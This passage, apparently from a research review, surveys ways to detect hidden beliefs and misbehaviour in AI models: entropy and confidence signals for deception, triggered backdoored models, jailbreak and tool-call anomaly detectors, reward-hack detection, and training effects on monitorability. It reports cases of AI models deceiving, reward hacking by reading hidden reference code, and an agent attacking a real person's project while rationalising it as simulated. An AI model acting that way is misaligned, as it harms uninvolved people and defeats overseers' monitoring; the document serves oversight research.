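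Token entropy can be high when a model is uncertain about wording but not about the facts. A model asked for the capital of France might give similar probabilities to "Paris", "It's" and "The" as the first word, even though all three lead to the same answer. Semantic entropy avoids this problem. The researcher samples several whole answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and applies the entropy formula to the groups. The answers about France would all fall into one group, giving a semantic entropy of 0. If the model gave a poet's birth year as 1871 in half of its answers and 1874 in the other half, the semantic entropy would be 0.69. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar described the idea in 2023, and a 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect made-up answers. It is less promising for detecting lies, because a model that tells the same lie every time also scores 0.

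A model can also state its uncertainty in words or as a percentage, but the stated level may be only weakly related to its token probabilities. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), approving, critical and even irrelevant remarks in the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the model's internal scores. Telling the models to base their stated confidence on their token probabilities made no significant difference.

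Unlike token entropy, semantic entropy and stated confidence are available to customers of the big providers.

### Innocent reasons for high entropy

An open-ended request allows many good continuations, so a poem usually has higher token entropy than the answer to an arithmetic problem. Entropy also varies within a response. The second half of a long word is nearly certain given the first half, while a model starting a new reasoning step might reasonably check its work or try another method. A difficult problem can have many such branching points even if the model isn't concealing anything.

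Entropy also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.56. A monitor can avoid this effect by recording the probabilities before the adjustment. But a high temperature also makes the software draw unlikely tokens more often, which can lead to text where the model's probabilities for the next token are more spread out.

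A model can assign different probabilities to the same words depending on the text before them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) kept each answer fixed and scored it after two contexts, a bare question and a prompt that also asked for the model's confidence. The scores differed, and the choice of context changed the comparison between stated and token confidence by about as much as the gap between the two.

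### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) compared six possible signs of deception in three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash). They used 100 ethical dilemmas from ThoughtCrime, 300 scenarios from DeceptionBench that give the model a reason to mislead someone, and 334 items from MASK that involve known facts or requests for disinformation. In one DeceptionBench scenario, the model has to advertise a counterfeit luxury item so that customers think it is authentic.

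Two of the system prompts asked for an ordinary answer, one neutral and one persuasive. Three others asked for a false answer that was stated plainly, made to look honest, or delivered with maximum certainty. With the neutral prompt, the models almost never deceived on the dilemmas, but Qwen did so in 47% of the DeceptionBench scenarios and 27% of the MASK items. The researchers call this emergent deception, although the scenarios often push the model towards it.

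Another model, GPT-5-Nano, labelled responses as deceptive or not using the question, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Its labels matched human judgments fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.92 on deceptive responses. They matched Claude Sonnet 5's labels on 82% of a sample and Gemini 3.8 Flash's on only 70%, so some of the labels are debatable.

In each response, the model also rated how likely its answer was to be factually correct (its stated belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (its commitment). The researchers then showed the answer to the same model in a new conversation, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of the reply "True". They also recorded the average probability of the tokens in the original response.

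The table shows the AUROC of each signal for deception under the two prompts that didn't ask for a falsehood.

| Signal | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK | GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | GPT-OSS, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stated belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 | 0.600 | 0.677 |
| Low commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 | 0.504 | 0.543 |
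| Commitment minus belief | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.705 | 0.819 | 0.476 | 0.653 |
| Low probability of "True" | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 | – | – |
| Commitment minus probability of "True" | 0.616 | 0.809 | 0.526 | 0.500 | – | – |
| Low average token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 | 0.754 | – |

Stated belief scored highest for Qwen and GLM, and the paper's abstract gives the top score of 0.884 as "0.89". Token probability beat stated belief only for GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench, where the score is based on 33 deceptive responses.

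The abstract also reports an AUROC of up to 0.99 for detecting deception that the prompt asked for. That figure comes from GPT-OSS on the ethical dilemmas, with responses to all five prompts pooled. Nearly all the deceptive responses came from the prompts that requested falsehoods, so a detector could score well just by recognising which kind of prompt the model had received. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the pooled scores hard to compare with those in the table.

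A model might also rate an answer low just because it was told to answer falsely. To test this, the researchers had each model rate its answers again in a new conversation without the instruction. Qwen and GPT-OSS still rated their false answers to the dilemmas as almost certainly incorrect. Ratings rose somewhat on the other two benchmarks but stayed low.

A low rating is harder to interpret when the answer isn't a factual claim. In the counterfeit example, Qwen suggested describing the item's luxurious look without naming a brand, then rated this advice "almost certainly incorrect". Advice can't be true or false in the usual sense, so the rating may reflect disapproval. The MASK results are easier to interpret because more of the items concern facts. But a model should also report low belief when it guesses honestly, so a monitor would have to distinguish those guesses from lies.

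The exact question also matters, because a monitor that asks only how confident the model is might get its commitment to the answer instead of its belief. When the prompt asked for maximum certainty instead of just an honest appearance, Qwen's average commitment to its deceptive answers on the dilemmas rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its stated belief fell slightly, from 0.07 to 0.05. People also seem to find committed answers more persuasive. Annotators compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, and in 37 of 47 choices they said the one with higher commitment was more likely to influence them.

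### Entropy moved in different directions

The same study measured how token entropy changed when the prompt asked for a falsehood. Each figure is the average change, in nats, from the neutral prompt on the same items.

| | Dilemmas, plain falsehood | Dilemmas, honest-looking falsehood | DeceptionBench, honest-looking falsehood | MASK, honest-looking falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.135 | −0.055 | −0.003 | +0.037 |
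| GPT-OSS | +0.155 | +0.226 | +0.140 | +0.094 |
| GLM | +0.042 | +0.073 | +0.006 | +0.024 |

GPT-OSS's word choices were consistently more uncertain when it had to state a falsehood. Qwen's were less uncertain when it had to state a falsehood plainly on the dilemmas, and its other three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. A monitor would therefore have to be set in advance to look for a rise or a fall in uncertainty, depending on the model, and for Qwen there may be no signal to detect.

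For GPT-OSS, one possible explanation is that lying changes the mix of reasoning and final ratings in the text. False answers to the dilemmas came with longer responses, and reasoning is less predictable than the fixed format of the ratings. The token probabilities suggest that this isn't the full explanation. With the honest-looking falsehood prompt, the average probability fell from 0.74 to 0.67 over the whole response and from 0.69 to 0.63 within the reasoning alone, though the researchers could locate the reasoning in only about half of these responses.

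Average token probability can depend more on which part of the response a monitor measures than on whether the model is lying. On the dilemmas with the neutral prompt, Qwen's average was 0.59 in its reasoning and 0.97 in its final answer. When the prompt asked for a falsehood, the final answer's average fell to between 0.77 and 0.85, a clearer change than in the response as a whole. GPT-OSS's answers stayed at about 0.97 throughout, so this measure also does not transfer between models.

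Further training also lowered the baseline. After the researchers trained Qwen on about 22,000 examples of unethical choices, its entropy with the neutral prompt fell by 0.10 to 0.19 nats, depending on the benchmark. That is about as large as the biggest change for Qwen in the table. These figures are all averages. The study scored the related token probability as a detector for single responses, but not entropy itself.

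### Models trained to answer falsely

Stated belief works only if the model treats its false answer as false. To test this limit, Asad and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to answer true-or-false questions wrongly when the message contained a trigger, such as a woman's first name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Six combinations of model and trigger worked well enough to analyse. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing false answers to prompts with the trigger from correct answers to prompts without it.

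| Model and trigger | Low stated belief | Low average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, woman's name | 0.62 | At least 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-27B, timestamp | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, greeting | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, timestamp | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, greeting | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, woman's name | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Token probability beat stated belief in four of the six cases, its best result in the study. But in these comparisons, every false answer followed a trigger and no correct answer did. The trigger may therefore have lowered the token probabilities, whether or not the answer was false. Comparing false and correct answers to prompts with the same trigger would help settle this. Gemma gave 97 false and 103 correct answers when the message contained a woman's name, so at least one combination of model and trigger has enough of both.

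Neither signal worked for Qwen2.5 with a woman's name. Its average belief in its false answers was 0.87, almost the same as in its correct ones. Models like this may not be lying in the ordinary sense, because training may have changed what they treat as true. Cooney and colleagues raise the same concern about other models trained to lie. A monitor that asks a model about its answer won't expose a falsehood the model has learned to endorse. Training a model to misreport its belief would also be an obvious way to beat the method, but Asad and colleagues didn't test this.

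### Entropy while the model reads a prompt

Researchers can also measure entropy before a model writes anything. As the model reads a prompt, it predicts the next token at every position, and researchers can compute the entropy of the provisional predictions from its middle layers. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether such entropies could identify jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Unlike token entropy at the output, this method needs access to the model's activations.

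The experiments compared three sets of harmful prompts with two sets of harmless ones in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. The most successful measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in a chosen direction. A fall counts as suspicious for Llama and Qwen, and a rise for Gemma. About two thirds of the way through the network, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.94 for both Llama and Qwen, and 0.76 for Gemma.

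Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the harmless prompts with other harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The AUROC fell to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.44. These values are below 0.5, so the harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones. They conclude that the measure responds to how a prompt is put together rather than to whether it is harmful.

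Prompt length might explain part of the result. A model has little context for the first few words of a prompt, so its entropy may fall early and then level off. A one-sentence prompt would consist mostly of the early fall, and the examples of harmless prompts that fooled the measure are all single sentences. Surface features of the prompt may also explain why, in Llama, the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.93 at the first layer, where the network has done hardly any processing. Longer prompts have more chances to contain a high value. The researchers leave comparisons with detectors based on length, topic or vocabulary to future work.

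The middle layers may not be essential either. The paper argues that simple averages carry little information, but in its supplementary results, average entropy at the last layer had an AUROC of 0.91 for Llama and 0.92 for Qwen, though only 0.64 for Gemma. Last-layer entropy is close to what ordinary token probabilities would provide.

This work detects unusual input, but gives no evidence that the model has recognised an attack or is considering whether to comply. The researchers didn't check whether any of the prompts succeeded, and they note that models trained to refuse or to reason at length may behave differently. Continuation variance tests indecision much more directly, because it measures whether a model might still either refuse or comply.

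### When the examples disagree

Entropy does rise when a model has contradictory evidence. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with a question mark in place of the operator. From "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", a model should infer that the question mark means addition. They then changed one example to fit a different operator, such as subtraction in "7 ? 2 = 5", while the others still indicated addition.

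In Qwen3-4B, average token entropy during the reasoning rose 22%, from 0.095 to 0.116 nats. The standard deviations were 0.024 and 0.022, so the gap is about 0.9 standard deviations. If those deviations describe the spread across individual responses and the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the AUROC would be about 0.74. That is respectable for such a simple signal, but the test had two advantages that a monitor in ordinary use would lack. The task was the same every time, and the software always chose the most likely token, which removes the randomness of sampling.

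This result comes closer to revealing a hidden state than the jailbreak work does. Probes found traces of both the correct and the conflicting operator in the middle layers, and when the altered example made Qwen3-4B err, the wrong answer matched the conflicting operator 81% of the time. The model therefore seems to have processed two competing rules. Jiao and colleagues also switched off two small groups of attention heads they had linked to the conflict. This lowered the entropy only to 0.115 for one group and 0.112 for the other, so most of the increase remained.

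The model was unsure about arithmetic, though, and a typing mistake in a user's spreadsheet could have the same effect. The study doesn't show that entropy would rise if a model had conflicting motives, such as wanting to help a user while suspecting a trap. A fixed entropy threshold also wouldn't carry over to other work. Qwen3-32B averaged 1.11 nats on the ethical dilemmas with the neutral prompt, more than ten times the figure here, though the models and sampling settings also differed.

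### Suspicion and stakes remain untested

Searches found no study of token entropy under test-like prompts or different stakes. Heidari and colleagues studied evaluation awareness in several ways but did not measure entropy.

The closest evidence on stakes is about stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on three sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence hardly changed, and it remained about as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is sensible, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be correct. But it means a monitor couldn't use stated confidence to detect whether a model had noticed the higher stakes. Token entropy could still rise with the stakes, because a model that notices a risk might consider more ways to continue.

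An experiment on an open-weight model could test this with the matched cues described earlier, such as a practice worksheet and a patient's infusion pump. The researchers would place the same finished chain of thought after each cue and measure the entropy at every token. Because the words would be identical, only the cue could cause a difference. If the model instead wrote a new chain of thought after each cue, the two texts would differ, and so would their entropy. The researchers would also need several control pairs of equally long cues unrelated to stakes or tests, because *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that changing the preceding text can alter the probabilities by itself.

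## Can the pattern of tool calls reveal a hidden belief or plan?

Most customers can't see an agent's token probabilities, but they can record every tool call that their own software carries out. Each record includes the tool's name, its arguments (such as which file to open) and the result. A monitor can also check the whole trajectory for the order of the calls and for repeated checks, retries and pauses.

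Suppose an agent has to repair a function that returns the wrong date. Most agents open the file, run the tests, edit the file and run the tests again. This one also looks up the machine's name, lists the machine's settings and reads the test file three times. It may be looking for signs that it is being evaluated, or it may be checking the time zone, a common cause of wrong dates. A monitor could easily detect the extra calls, but couldn't determine from them which explanation was right.

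### Learning what is normal

Anomaly detection starts from a collection of ordinary runs and scores how far a new run departs from them. A simple version counts which tool usually follows which. If *p* is the share of past cases in which agents made the same next call after the same previous one, a run with *n* such steps gets the score

score = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*

Suppose that after editing a file, agents ran the tests 80% of the time, opened another file 18% of the time and searched the web 2% of the time. These steps would add 0.22, 1.71 and 3.91 to the sum. The monitor flags runs whose average is above a threshold. This method needs no examples of misbehaviour, but it measures only rarity. A web search gets the same score whether it is for documentation or a leaked answer.

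*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds more detailed templates from the logs of a gateway, software that sits between an agent and its tools and records each tool's input and output. It uses no prompts or reasoning. TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels by the order in which they are normally called, then splits each run into short units. If a clinic's agent analyses a patient's symptoms and then contacts both orthopaedics and psychiatry, the run becomes two units, one for each department. A language model then summarises the conditions that normally lead to each action, such as knee or arm pain for an orthopaedic referral. A new run fails if its calls come in an unfamiliar order, or if the order is familiar but the content doesn't fit these conditions, as when foot pain leads to a referral to the ear, nose and throat department.

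The researchers tested TraceAegis on a clinic agent and a purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, it caught 96% of the abnormal clinic traces and 93% of the abnormal purchasing traces. In an exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 attacks that disrupted the sequence of an agent's tool calls.

The paper doesn't report false-positive rates, but its other figures imply rates of 1% to 36%, depending on the language model and the scenario. With DeepSeek-V3, they are 3% and 7%. Some of the improvement comes from flagging more traces overall. On the clinic traces, GPT-OSS-120B alone caught 78% of the abnormal cases and wrongly flagged 2% of the normal ones. With TraceAegis, it caught 97% and wrongly flagged 8%.

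Both agents follow a fixed workflow, which makes them well suited to templates. A coding agent can reach the same result through many sequences of calls, so a template-based system would probably encounter unfamiliar but harmless sequences much more often.

### Learning from artificial faults

A detector can also learn from faulty trajectories. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, made these from successful trajectories in mathematics, reasoning, coding, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. They changed one step and had a language model continue from there. Some changes introduced faulty reasoning or a wrong tool call, some added a pointless loop, and others had the agent carry on after the task was finished or had become impossible. This gave them 31,742 faulty trajectories, each paired with its original, and they knew exactly where each fault began.

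The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to judge whether a trajectory was faulty and to name the first bad step. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faulty and normal trajectories, was 0.82, compared with 0.70 without the training. The trained model located and described the fault correctly in 54% of cases, while no untrained model did so in more than 9%. On physical tasks that the researchers had left out of training, its macro-F1 was 0.83. They report no false-positive rate, but judging by the macro-F1 scores, the overall error rate was probably about one verdict in six.

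The detector might partly have learned to recognise the style of the model that wrote the continuations, because only the faulty trajectories contain that model's text. The test on new tasks doesn't rule this out, because the faulty trajectories there came from the same process. TrajAD also reads the agent's reasoning, so its results don't show how much a monitor could learn from tool calls alone.

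### Does the sequence matter, or the content?

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detection from the metadata of tool calls with detection from their content. It used RAS-Eval, a set of 605 normal agent sessions and 3,797 sessions in which an attacker had tampered with a tool's input, output or both. One version of the detector received only the order of the calls and their metadata: the name of each tool, a numerical fingerprint of its arguments and the length of its response. Another received the order of the calls and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the arguments and responses.

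The detector's AUROC was 0.64 with metadata and 0.92 with content. A simpler classifier built from decision trees reached 0.975 on the same content. The attacks mostly changed the text passing between the agent and its tools, not which tools it used, so the sequence of tool calls contained little evidence of them. Small changes were hard to detect even with content. In one test run, the detector caught 87% of the attacks that altered both inputs and outputs, but only 37% of those that altered an input alone.

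The metadata detector scored much higher before Zavrak corrected a flaw in the usual way of testing. RAS-Eval contains 80 tasks, each with many sessions. If a researcher divides the sessions at random, the same tasks appear in both the training and test data. Because different tasks use different tools, a detector can then score well by learning which tasks tended to involve attacks. The metadata detector had an AUROC of 0.90 with a random division, but only 0.64 when Zavrak tested it on tasks that were not in the training data. A similar detector that used content fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Likewise, a monitor trained to detect test awareness from tool calls might instead learn to recognise the tasks that researchers use as tests.

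The content result might reflect one model's writing style, because all the attacked sessions came from that model, while the normal sessions came from eight. Zavrak found no sign that the metadata identified the model.

False-positive rates vary widely between detectors and between datasets:

| Detector | Data | Bad cases caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | Clinic agent | 96% | 3% |
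| TraceAegis with Gemma-3-27B | Clinic agent | 93% | 36% |
| Zavrak, decision trees on content | RAS-Eval | 93% | 7% |
| Zavrak, decision trees on content | ATBench | 61% | 21% |
| Earlier detector cited by Zavrak | Synthetic traces | Not given | 66.7% |

ATBench is harder than RAS-Eval because its sessions are short, typically two or three calls, and its attacks are subtler. The detector in the last row came from a study of attack patterns over time that used about 35,000 artificial records. The detector flagged two of every three innocent cases. Even a false-alarm rate of 3% can be too high when misbehaviour is rare.

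The metadata result shows that tool names and response lengths are weak evidence of an attack. None of these detectors used pauses or the number of reasoning tokens between calls, so the result doesn't show whether measuring deliberation effort within a trajectory would improve detection.

### Comparing runs side by side

Someone judging a single run has to decide from memory what an honest one would look like. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested whether monitors detect reward hacking better when they see several runs at once. Their benchmark, the unrelated TRACE mentioned earlier, contains 517 coding runs, 249 of them honest, which Claude Opus 4.5 generated and three software engineers reviewed. Other language models then searched for reward hacking in one run at a time or in groups of five or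 ten. GPT-5.2 performed best, and its "detection rate" rose from 45% on single runs to 63% when it could compare several.

The detection rate is a macro-F1 score, so 63% doesn't mean GPT-5.2 caught 63% of the hacks. On an even mix of honest and cheating runs, random guessing would score about 50%, so 45% is poor. On the same mix, a detector so cautious that it never raised a false alarm would score 45% by catching one hack in eight, and 63% by catching about one in three. Claude Opus 4.5 was similarly cautious on single trajectories, flagging only real hacks but missing most of them. It gained the most from comparison, improving by 34 points with groups of ten.

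The models identified the kind of hack more accurately when most runs in the group were honest, which is encouraging because most real runs are probably honest. A common error was to excuse a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted the result. Comparing runs may help prevent this error, since an honest run shows what the user should have received.

#### Searching without labels

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, use comparison to look for misbehaviour that nobody has described yet. A language model summarises each tool call in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for its likely purpose, without the details of the task. Software then places the summaries on a map, with similar actions close together. For a group of runs *g*, such as all the runs by one model, each point on the map gets the value

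Δ = (density of *g*'s actions) − (average density of the other groups' actions)

A person reads some of the actions where Δ is high and decides whether anything is wrong.

The researchers applied this to Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been deleted from a software project. MiniMax-M2.5 made an unusual cluster of calls that read the project's history, which still contained the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12 points.

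MiniMax-M2.5 also became much slower after the repair, taking 1,404 seconds, up from 376. Cheating therefore went with less effort here, unlike in the mathematics models whose reasoning length gave no warning. But these times are for the model before and after the repair, so they don't show that a monitor could identify a single cheating run by its speed.

Reading a project's history is often legitimate, which makes this cheat hard to recognise from one call. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar call from another benchmark, it described the call as "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report of the exploit. With Hodoscope, a reviewer found the first confirmed case of cheating within about four actions on each of three benchmarks, compared with between 6 and 91 when picking actions at random.

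The method depends on a difference between groups, so Δ stays near zero if every model cheats equally often. A single bad run may not be enough to form a cluster. A distinctive cluster may also reflect a harmless preference for one way of debugging.

### From unusual actions to beliefs

These systems catch attacks, faults, loops and cheating, all of which a careful reader can confirm from the record. But an agent can believe it is being tested and still make exactly the same tool calls. None of these teams tried to detect such a belief. Training a detector for it would require trajectories labelled by what the agent believed, and every available labelling method produces some errors.

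If an agent acts differently when it expects a test, its actions are some evidence of whether it expects one. The earlier experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, in which one line about a benchmark cut the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, allows a rough estimate of how strong that evidence is. Suppose half of all runs include the line. Then 83% of the runs with a shortcut come from prompts without it, so a shortcut is decent evidence that the prompt didn't mention a benchmark. But only 58% of the runs without a shortcut come from prompts with the line, so the absence of a shortcut is weak evidence that the prompt included it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, which barely reacted to the line, even a shortcut would be almost no evidence either way. A monitor would therefore need separate calibration for each version.

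The estimate concerns what the prompt stated, not what the model believed. To compare tool use in tests and in deployment, researchers need a test environment that agents don't already recognise as artificial. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built one, and the models they tested could not reliably tell its trajectories from real deployment. Such environments may be getting harder to build. In an evaluation that included Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, AISI found that every model could reliably make the distinction when asked.

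In such an environment, a researcher could run the same tasks with paired cues of the kind described earlier. The tasks shouldn't depend on the machine's name, its network or the history of the files, so that an agent has no ordinary reason to look them up. Counting those lookups would directly test whether suspicion makes an agent search for signs of a test. But an agent already convinced it was being tested would have no reason to search, so a low count could mean either certainty or no suspicion. A Hodoscope map of the two groups of runs might also reveal differences that nobody had thought to count.

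### A case where actions did not follow the facts

In July 2026, UK AISI tested whether agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It gave them access to the real internet and turned off the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

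According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security staff discovered the problem when they noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. But the record of the agents' actions did not establish what they had believed. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers were still unsure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

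In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by experiment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, the software regularly has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took one of these summaries from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its tool calls so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

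With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The consequence for a monitor follows from Bayes' rule:

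odds of a belief after seeing an action = odds before × (chance of the action with the belief ÷ chance without it)

If an agent attacks just as often when it believes the target is real as when it believes the target is simulated, the fraction is 1, and seeing an attack should not change anyone's estimate of what the agent believed.

The experiment supports two explanations. Mythos 5 may have registered that the target was real and attacked anyway, or it may have reached a different conclusion while working on the task than it did when someone asked. Järviniemi and colleagues lean towards a version of the second explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. While attacking, the model often stated that the maintainer was simulated and gave bad reasons. For instance, it inferred from a file meant for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use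 such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap was clear in only three models (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5) when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. A monitor that questioned a copy of an agent to learn its belief might likewise get an answer that didn't match whatever was guiding the agent's actions.

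Restraint is no easier to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. The record of tool calls may look the same whether an agent holds back because it cares about the maintainer or because it expects to be examined.

Reading the reasoning would have been of limited help. Individual models explicitly considered real-world harm in 11% to 57% of their runs that included an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, which suggests that the company's monitor would probably have accepted the model's false claim that its target was simulated.

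Whether an agent attacks is a coarse measure, and the evidence might still affect finer features of the trajectory. The edited summaries would be a good way to test this because they hold the task and the moment constant. A researcher could compare how many checks the agent makes before acting, and how many tokens of reasoning it writes between calls, when the summary contains 0, 4 or 16 additions. Extra text can shorten reasoning by itself, so the test would need a control with additions of equal length on unrelated subjects. A change in these features would be the first sign in this case that the evidence had affected the agent's work as well as its answers.

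A monitor may be able to prevent harm without knowing what the model believes, because tool calls can show whether a target is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

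## Would the signal survive further training?

Researchers tested all of these detectors on specific models, but developers keep training new models. Some of that training rewards short reasoning to save money, and some may penalise whatever a monitor flags. Either could weaken a signal that works today.

### Rewards for short reasoning

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three ways of making open-weight models reason more briefly. ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed limit during training, so only responses that would run past the limit face any pressure. L1 adds a line such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to the prompt and deducts reward for missing the target in either direction. A group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem and gives each one

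length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

Correct responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens would score 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5. The method then scales these scores and adds them to the reward for correctness. Wrong answers earn no reward for being short.

The training used only 2,223 competition mathematics problems, yet it shortened some models' reasoning by 70% or more on other tasks. Training a model on mathematics could therefore make a monitor's baselines for medical or legal questions outdated.

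How useful length remains as a signal depends on which tokens training removes. The table applies three idealised kinds of shortening to the nine invented answers used earlier to explain AUROC.

| Change in reasoning length | AUROC | Suspicious answers caught with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1 of 4 |
| Every answer becomes 70% shorter | 0.70 | 1 of 4 |
| Answers over 1,500 tokens shrink to 1,500 | 0.65 | 0 of 4 |
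| Every answer has the requested length | 0.50 | 0 of 4 |

A uniform cut does no lasting harm to the signal. The old threshold of 1,500 tokens would flag nothing, because the longest answer now has 900, but a threshold of 450 would work exactly as the old one did. The limit does more harm than its AUROC suggests, because it leaves two suspicious and two innocent answers tied at 1,500 tokens. Any threshold that catches a suspicious answer therefore also flags at least two of the five innocent ones.

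Real training could be more selective. A length penalty discourages reasoning that doesn't help earn the reward, and wondering whether a problem is a test seldom helps solve it, so that reasoning might disappear first. But a group penalty also discourages unusually long runs, which could reduce the random variation that makes single cases hard to judge. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not compare reasoning lengths across hidden states, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

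### How length affects a text monitor

The same study measured how well another model could detect outside influence by reading the shortened reasoning. It used g-mean², a score from Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 study. In its simplest form, the score is the share of bad cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it passes. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and random guessing scores 0.25.

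In one test, medical questions included a sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", where A was wrong. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 when L1 training with a 512-token target heavily compressed its reasoning. All three models' scores fell by more than 0.2 at this target, but the drop was 0.1 or less in most other settings. When the influence was the user's opinions, no trained model's score fell more than 0.08 below its original value.

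How much a model's output had shortened from the original model's predicted the loss better than its final length did. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target still wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Some models stopped mentioning the colleagues. Others said the colleagues agreed with a medical argument, so the monitor had no reason to treat the colleagues' remark as the cause of the answer.

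Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe two earlier studies with conflicting results. One confirmed in toy tasks that a length penalty makes reasoning harder to monitor, while the other found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count. Some models in the second study began reasoning in Chinese, which presumably lowered their word count without reducing their reasoning, because Chinese has no spaces between words.

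OpenAI's results are more favourable to long reasoning. Guan and colleagues ran models at several effort levels and found that monitorability, or how easily a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its output, generally rose with reasoning length. They also followed early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max through reinforcement learning. Monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable drop midway through the Codex run. These changes largely tracked the number of reasoning tokens. The later paper *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that such early gains depend strongly on the training data and don't appear in every model.

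This is consistent with the earlier finding that unfaithful chains of thought are longer. That finding came from comparing a model's answers at one setting, while OpenAI compared different settings and stages of training. More effort could make a model's reasoning more informative overall, even if its unfaithful chains of thought are still longer than its faithful ones at any given setting.

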